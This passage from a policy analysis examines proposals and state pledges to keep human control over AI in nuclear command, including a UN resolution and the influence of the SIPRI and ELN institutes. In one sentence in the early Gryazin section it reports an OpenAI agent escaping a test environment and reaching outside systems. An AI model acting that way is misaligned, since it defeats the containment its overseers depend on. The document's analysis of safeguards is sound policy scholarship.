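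The non-binding declaration calls for human control, longer decision times, better crisis communications, fail-safe reviews, and a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. "Reckless" would be a poor legal test because every government will describe its own integration as careful.

In his commentary for the European Leadership Network, Gryazin treats the treaty as a serious proposal but expects it to take a long time. He wants governments to update existing tools first. They could exchange their national principles on human control and give notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, much as European states already exchange military information under the Vienna Document, an agreement from the end of the cold war. He also argues for several layers of barriers to keep AI tools from data and functions they have no permission to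 use, citing a recent breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. He does not claim that the agent could have entered a nuclear network.

Gryazin puts most weight on preserving time, including through de-alerting, which means making weapons take longer to launch. If a missile needs hours of preparation, a false alarm is less dangerous, whether or not AI produced it. Some de-alerting steps, such as storing warheads away from missiles, are also physical, so they may be easier to check than code.

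States keep missiles ready because they fear a first strike, and de-alerting would increase that fear. China has recently moved towards higher alert. SIPRI's October report suggests that states could begin by recognising the particular risk of launching on a warning that depends on AI.

The Firebreaks project is meant to turn such ideas into specific options. The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the ELN are running it in stages. Experts first draw up a menu of policies. The project then uses feedback, including from tabletop exercises, to judge whether the policies would work in the United States. Finally, the ELN uses its European network to find specialists on other nuclear-armed countries, who consider whether the results apply there.

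The partners consider the American policy of requiring a human action to carry out a president's decision necessary but not sufficient. Their method should produce more detailed advice than a declaration can. Its weakness is the order of its stages, because a menu of options experts designed around American command may not suit a country that organises the decision differently or publishes nothing about it. Shanahan observed that no other nuclear power organises its decisions exactly as the United States does.

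### Where the two sets of proposals differ

Writers for both institutes think a general promise of human control is not enough. Both also recommend fail-safe reviews, hotlines and talks in existing forums. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

The two institutes' proposals differ on what should happen while governments talk. Saltini's moratorium would keep high-risk AI out of nuclear command until states had reason to think it safe, while SIPRI's gradual approach would let states keep adopting AI as they negotiated limits for each function. SIPRI's proposed ban is stricter than the rest of its programme, but it covers a weapon that probably does not exist yet, whereas several armed forces may soon want the software covered by the moratorium.

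A moratorium that lasts until someone proves the software safe could last indefinitely, because there are too few nuclear crises to test the software on. It would also delay any tool that reduced false alarms. Gradual talks may produce rules only after armed forces have installed the systems and come to depend on them. But the gradual approach copes better with cheating, because its reviews and standards protect a state whatever its rivals do. A moratorium could end after one credible report of a secret programme.

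Saltini's thresholds offer a possible compromise. A government could pause AI wherever a single unchecked error could reach a leader, and allow it where people or other systems would catch the error. Governments would still need an agreed method for telling these cases apart. The Washington workshop found that even the United States had no known guidance for doing so.

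## State pledges of human control and the institutes' influence on them

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said, in some form, that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, describes a "broad but loose consensus". It lists no pledge by Israel or North Korea.

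| Date | Statement | Nuclear-armed states | Main wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Defence AI strategy | United Kingdom | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| July 2022 | Joint working paper | France, United Kingdom, United States | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" |
| October 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review | United States | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions |
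| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action | France, Pakistan, United Kingdom, United States | Same as the joint working paper |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement | China, United States | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| November 2025 | Arms control white paper | China | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
| February 2026 | Statement in Geneva | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
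| May 2026 | National report | Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" |
| May 2026 | National report | United States | A human "in the loop" in "all cases" |

None of these statements is a treaty, and a later government could drop any of them without breaking international law.

### The first pledges, 2022

Britain's promise applied "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so it did not rule out using AI in them. The British government also urged other nuclear powers to make similar commitments. The phrase "human political control" concerns who holds authority at the top and leaves the roles of officers and software lower down largely undefined.

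Weeks later, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint working paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their pledge of human control is broader than Britain's own, because it covers "informing" a decision as well as carrying it out. The three states also promise procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. That passage does not mention AI, but Su and colleagues think that, together with the pledge, it implies some restraint in adopting AI, and backups where governments do adopt it.

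The American Nuclear Posture Review followed in October. It too required human involvement in both informing and executing a decision, and it applied this requirement to ending nuclear use as well as starting it.

A posture review sets out one administration's policy. Instead of producing a new one, the Pentagon under Donald Trump chose to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review", according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). The Trump administration still renewed the pledge in its May 2026 report to the treaty's members, promising to keep a human in the loop for both "informing and executing" the president's decisions.

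### A sentence that disappeared and came back

In February 2023 the State Department published a declaration on military AI and invited other countries to join it. Its sentence on human control of nuclear weapons closely followed the 2022 working paper, and the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* described it as a central proposal. The United States dropped the sentence before formally launching the declaration that November. American officials said that consultations with allies had shown the subject needed "much more discussion". Some non-nuclear governments feared that the sentence would legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but this did not commit them to anything about nuclear command.

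The United States kept asking other states to make the same pledge. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said the United States would welcome "a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*, which cited Reuters. He added that a joint statement by the five recognised nuclear powers would be very welcome.

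The second REAIM summit, in South Korea that September, restored the sentence in its Blueprint for Action. More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint. Most have no nuclear weapons, so they were stating what they expect of others. Pakistan also endorsed it, becoming the first nuclear-armed state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept the wording. It later told the United Nations that it supported the principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to do the same. China attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint, and neither did India.

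China accepted a narrower commitment two months later, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of a Pacific trade summit. Each government published its own account of the agreement. Both accounts mention "the decision to use nuclear weapons" but not the information on which that decision would be based. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argues that the statement was still useful because it reduced fears that a major power would automate a launch decision and showed that rivals could agree on the subject.

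The United States also put a version of the principle into law. Under the defence act for 2025, American policy is that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. It is the only one of these statements in a statute. It is narrower than the 2022 posture review because it covers the execution of a decision but not the warning and advice that come before it.

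### The General Assembly vote of 2025

Non-nuclear states then tried to turn the pledges into a general demand. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico submitted a draft resolution in October 2025, according to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Klare reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) that the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

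In the final text, the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, whether or not they contain AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that those systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Both requests apply "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", so a government can support human control without accepting that anyone may use the weapons. The resolution does not bind states.

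No nuclear-armed state voted for it. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Five of the states that opposed it or abstained had already accepted human control of nuclear decisions in some form.

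The United States explained its position most fully when it opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general. It objected to "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". It had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier, before Trump returned to office. The nuclear resolution also went further than the existing pledges, since it covered entire command systems and called for public doctrine. This may be why Britain and France opposed it even though it quoted their own promise with approval.

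Four days before the Assembly voted, China published a white paper on arms control. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a SIPRI survey, Saalman (2026) notes that the paper returned to the phrase "relevant weapon systems", which China had used in 2021, and did not repeat the explicit reference to nuclear weapons that Xi had accepted in Lima. If "relevant weapon systems" include nuclear weapons, this wording covers more than the final decision to use them. But China did not say that they do, and she concludes that its position remains ambiguous and could change.

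### Summits and conferences in 2026

The pledges spread in 2026, but the international meetings that might have developed them achieved little. In February India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control. The REAIM process held its third summit in A Coruña, Spain. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, told an assembly of Nobel laureates that the process lacked American, Russian and Chinese support. The United States had endorsed the 2024 Blueprint, so this was a retreat from its earlier position.

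Chatham House mentioned reports of an emerging consensus at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May. The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, so any shared language on AI was lost. The reports that governments had submitted individually remained, and France's referred back to the 2022 working paper.

Russia made its clearest nuclear pledge so far in its report. In comments on an earlier UN resolution, it had called human control an "important constraint" on AI weapons in general, but rejected terms such as "meaningful human control" because international law does not define them. According to an unofficial translation of the report, Russia gives human judgement a "decisive role" and promises strict oversight by the country's highest political and military leaders. That wording might still permit a system like Perimetr, as long as leaders decide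 when to switch it on.

Trump met Xi in Beijing the same month. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), an article from the American think tank CNAS, had urged Trump to reaffirm human control and let experts work out what it means in practice. The Arms Control Association's July fact sheet records no such reaffirmation.

The two leaders met again in Washington on 24 September. SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), an essay by Saalman and Su, describes two results, a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a November deadline for technical talks. Foreign ministry and State Department officials had dominated Xi's meetings with Biden. In 2026 trade officials and company executives played a much larger part, which Saalman and Su think made specific mechanisms easier to discuss.

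Trade officials and executives can probably do more about a failure in a commercial model than about a missile warning system, which belongs to the armed forces. The new format may therefore produce practical agreements about AI without advancing the nuclear pledge that Biden and Xi made. The outcome of the November talks is unclear.

Governments held a three-day "informal exchange" on military AI in Geneva in June. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices, and Kimball judged it inconclusive. The 2025 resolution also put AI in nuclear command back on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. That October, SIPRI held three events alongside the disarmament committee, including one on AI and nuclear escalation.

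### How anyone could tell whether research mattered

Both institutes write partly for governments, and many of the pledges resemble what their researchers recommend. This resemblance is weak evidence that the institutes influenced the pledges, because governments and researchers had been arguing about human control of weapons for years before the first nuclear pledge.

Publication dates can rule out a study as the cause of a state's pledge, but they can't show that an earlier study had any effect. Shared wording is better evidence of influence when the words are unusual. The phrase "human control" in both a SIPRI paper and a government statement shows very little, because two writers could easily choose it independently. A distinctive definition that appeared first in the paper and then in the statement would show much more.

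A citation in an official document would show that someone in government knew the research, but diplomatic texts rarely cite research institutes, so the lack of a citation is only weak evidence against influence. Workshops with officials and briefings commissioned by a ministry show that researchers had access, but not that anyone changed their mind. A ministry may commission a study because it already agrees with the likely conclusion.

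The best evidence of the institutes' influence would come from inside the negotiations, such as a draft that changed after a briefing or a diplomat's account of where a sentence came from. No such evidence has emerged for these pledges.

### The 2022 pledges came too early for most of the research

The ELN published Saltini's study of the five nuclear powers in November 2023, more than a year after the joint working paper, and SIPRI published its papers on governing AI in nuclear forces in 2025. These publications appeared too late to have influenced the 2022 pledges.

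SIPRI's 2020 report, which called for talks on limiting AI in nuclear forces, appeared early enough to have influenced the pledges, but they more closely match the January 2021 recommendations of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons" and that the United States discuss AI and crisis stability with Russia and China. Over the next four years, the United States made the pledge, publicly asked both countries to match it and agreed a version with China.

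Even the commission's influence is only probable, because the 2022 texts do not use its wording. The commission's word "authorize" covers one moment, while the working paper covers everything critical to informing a decision. The three governments also described their promise as "consistent with long-standing policy", so they may have written down what they already did.

In the ELN's case, the government may have influenced the researchers. The State Department paid for Saltini's study after the United States had adopted its policy, and she identified the American position as the most explicit of the five. The study is therefore poor evidence that the ELN shaped American policy, although the funding does not make her finding wrong.

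### The agreements of 2024

The REAIM Blueprint's pledge of human control repeats the 2022 working paper almost word for word, so its drafters did not need researchers to supply the wording. Research might have helped persuade governments to restore the pledge after the United States dropped it in 2023, but there is no public evidence of this.

The case that the ELN influenced state pledges is stronger for the months before the Lima meeting. In 2023 Saltini suggested a joint pledge by the five recognised nuclear powers. About six months after her main study came out, Dean asked for a statement from the same five. His department had funded the study, so his colleagues had probably seen the idea.

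But the five powers already met as a group, an obvious format for such a statement. Britain had been urging other nuclear states to follow its example since June 2022. CNAS also reports that the agreement with Xi took "a year of grinding diplomacy", which suggests that the main work took place between governments. The resulting statement came from two states and was worded more narrowly than the American policy Saltini had described.

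Unofficial meetings are another possible route to influence. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who wrote for SIPRI's East Asian volume, has taken part in several between Chinese and American experts. In *Chinese perspectives on arms control and strategic stability in emerging technologies* (2025), he reports that some China–US and China–Europe dialogues are exploring how to broaden the Biden–Xi commitment. He also reports that the points made in a 2021 joint report by Chinese and American researchers on cyber threats to nuclear command "were not reflected in US-China policy outcomes".

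### The UN resolution and the pledges that followed

The General Assembly's resolution has the most in common with the institutes' research. It warns of hallucinations, misleading outputs and shorter decision times, all of which Saltini covered in her 2025 brief. It also asks states to put human control into practice as well as affirm it, which was the main message of SIPRI's March 2025 paper. Both publications came out before the sponsors submitted their draft on 16 October. SIPRI's longer report on governance also appeared in October, probably too late to shape the draft.

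The resolution's sponsors do not seem to have worked closely from either institute's publications. The resolution lists "cognitive and automation biases impacting training data and algorithmic design" among the technical limitations of AI, whereas both institutes locate automation bias in the person using a system. Someone copying from their reports would probably have avoided this mistake. The drafters seem to have used terms already in general circulation, which the institutes and many other researchers had helped to spread.

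The resolution quotes earlier government pledges and refers to UN documents, but names no research institute. SIPRI's and the ELN's work could plausibly have influenced it, but that influence is hard to separate from that of others writing about the same dangers.

China's white paper is evidence that the institutes did not influence its wording. SIPRI's researchers had asked governments to specify what human control covers, but China published a vaguer formula than the one it had already accepted. India's pledge came in the same month as Saalman's survey, so neither can have had much effect on the other. The survey had found Indian officials reluctant to discuss nuclear uses of AI at all.

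SIPRI's influence on the hotline that Trump and Xi discussed is uncertain. In October 2025, eleven months before the Washington summit, Su and colleagues suggested hotlines for military operations involving AI. But the American summit team had itself raised the idea by May 2026, according to Chatham House, and Moscow and Washington had used a hotline since 1963. The new hotline is for AI incidents, which may not involve armed forces. SIPRI's essay on the summit came out six weeks afterwards, so it could influence only the talks that were due to follow.

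SIPRI's access to officials is easier to establish. Sweden's mission to the United Nations co-hosted the October 2026 event on nuclear escalation, and a Swedish foreign ministry official opened it. According to SIPRI, the panel included Chris King, who heads the weapons of mass destruction branch of the UN disarmament office. The Dutch and German missions worked with the institute on the other two events. People who help prepare UN texts therefore hear its arguments directly. It is unknown whether this has led any of them to change a vote or the wording of a text.

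### What else could explain the pledges

A nuclear-armed state gives up very little by promising human control if it never intended to automate the decision to use nuclear weapons. Armed forces were already cautious about new software in nuclear command, and most pledges still allow them to use AI for warning and planning. Existing policy and military caution are enough to explain the 2022 pledges.

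Leaders also have a personal interest in the rule. Jiang writes that a pledge between China and the United States should stop "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions, and so secure the national leadership's absolute control. China's white paper also gives preventing "unauthorized actions" as a purpose of human control. A president or party leader has much the same reason to fear losing authority to a program as to a general. This may be why governments that distrust one another could agree on human control of the final decision before anything else.

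The United States also had a motive in its rivalry with China and Russia. After making its own pledge, it could publicly press them to do the same, regardless of what SIPRI or the European Leadership Network had written.

Non-nuclear states' unease about legitimising nuclear use helped to remove the sentence in 2023, but these states made up most of the support for the 2024 Blueprint and wrote the 2025 resolution. RSIS credits them with continuing to shape the rules while nuclear-armed states voted no or abstained. Outside research probably matters most to non-nuclear states, because a small foreign ministry without its own nuclear specialists needs SIPRI's explanations more than the Pentagon does.

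### From wording to conduct

A government can change its pledge without changing what its armed forces do. To show an effect on their conduct, it would have to point to something like a cancelled program, a stricter test or a contract that requires officers to have access to raw sensor data.

Most of the public evidence concerns wider use of AI. In March 2026 Richard Correll, the commander of American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission and helped it interpret vast amounts of data. Saalman's survey reports that the American national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons, use OpenAI's models, and that the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan puts competitiveness ahead of regulation.

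None of this breaks the American pledge, since people may still be checking the output and making the decisions. But the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing" the president as well as for carrying out an order. Outsiders cannot tell how Correll's command applies that promise to software that sorts intelligence. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) points out that governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold one another to account. Kimball adds that the major nuclear powers have held no sustained talks on how to apply the principle.

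The institutes could have changed military conduct through the pledges only if their research altered a pledge's text and that text then altered a military programme. There is little public evidence of the first step and almost none of the second. The institutes could also have influenced programmes more directly, for instance if an officer who attended a workshop later asked for a second sensor to check an AI tool. Governments keep such decisions secret, so outsiders may be unable to confirm this kind of influence even if it occurred.
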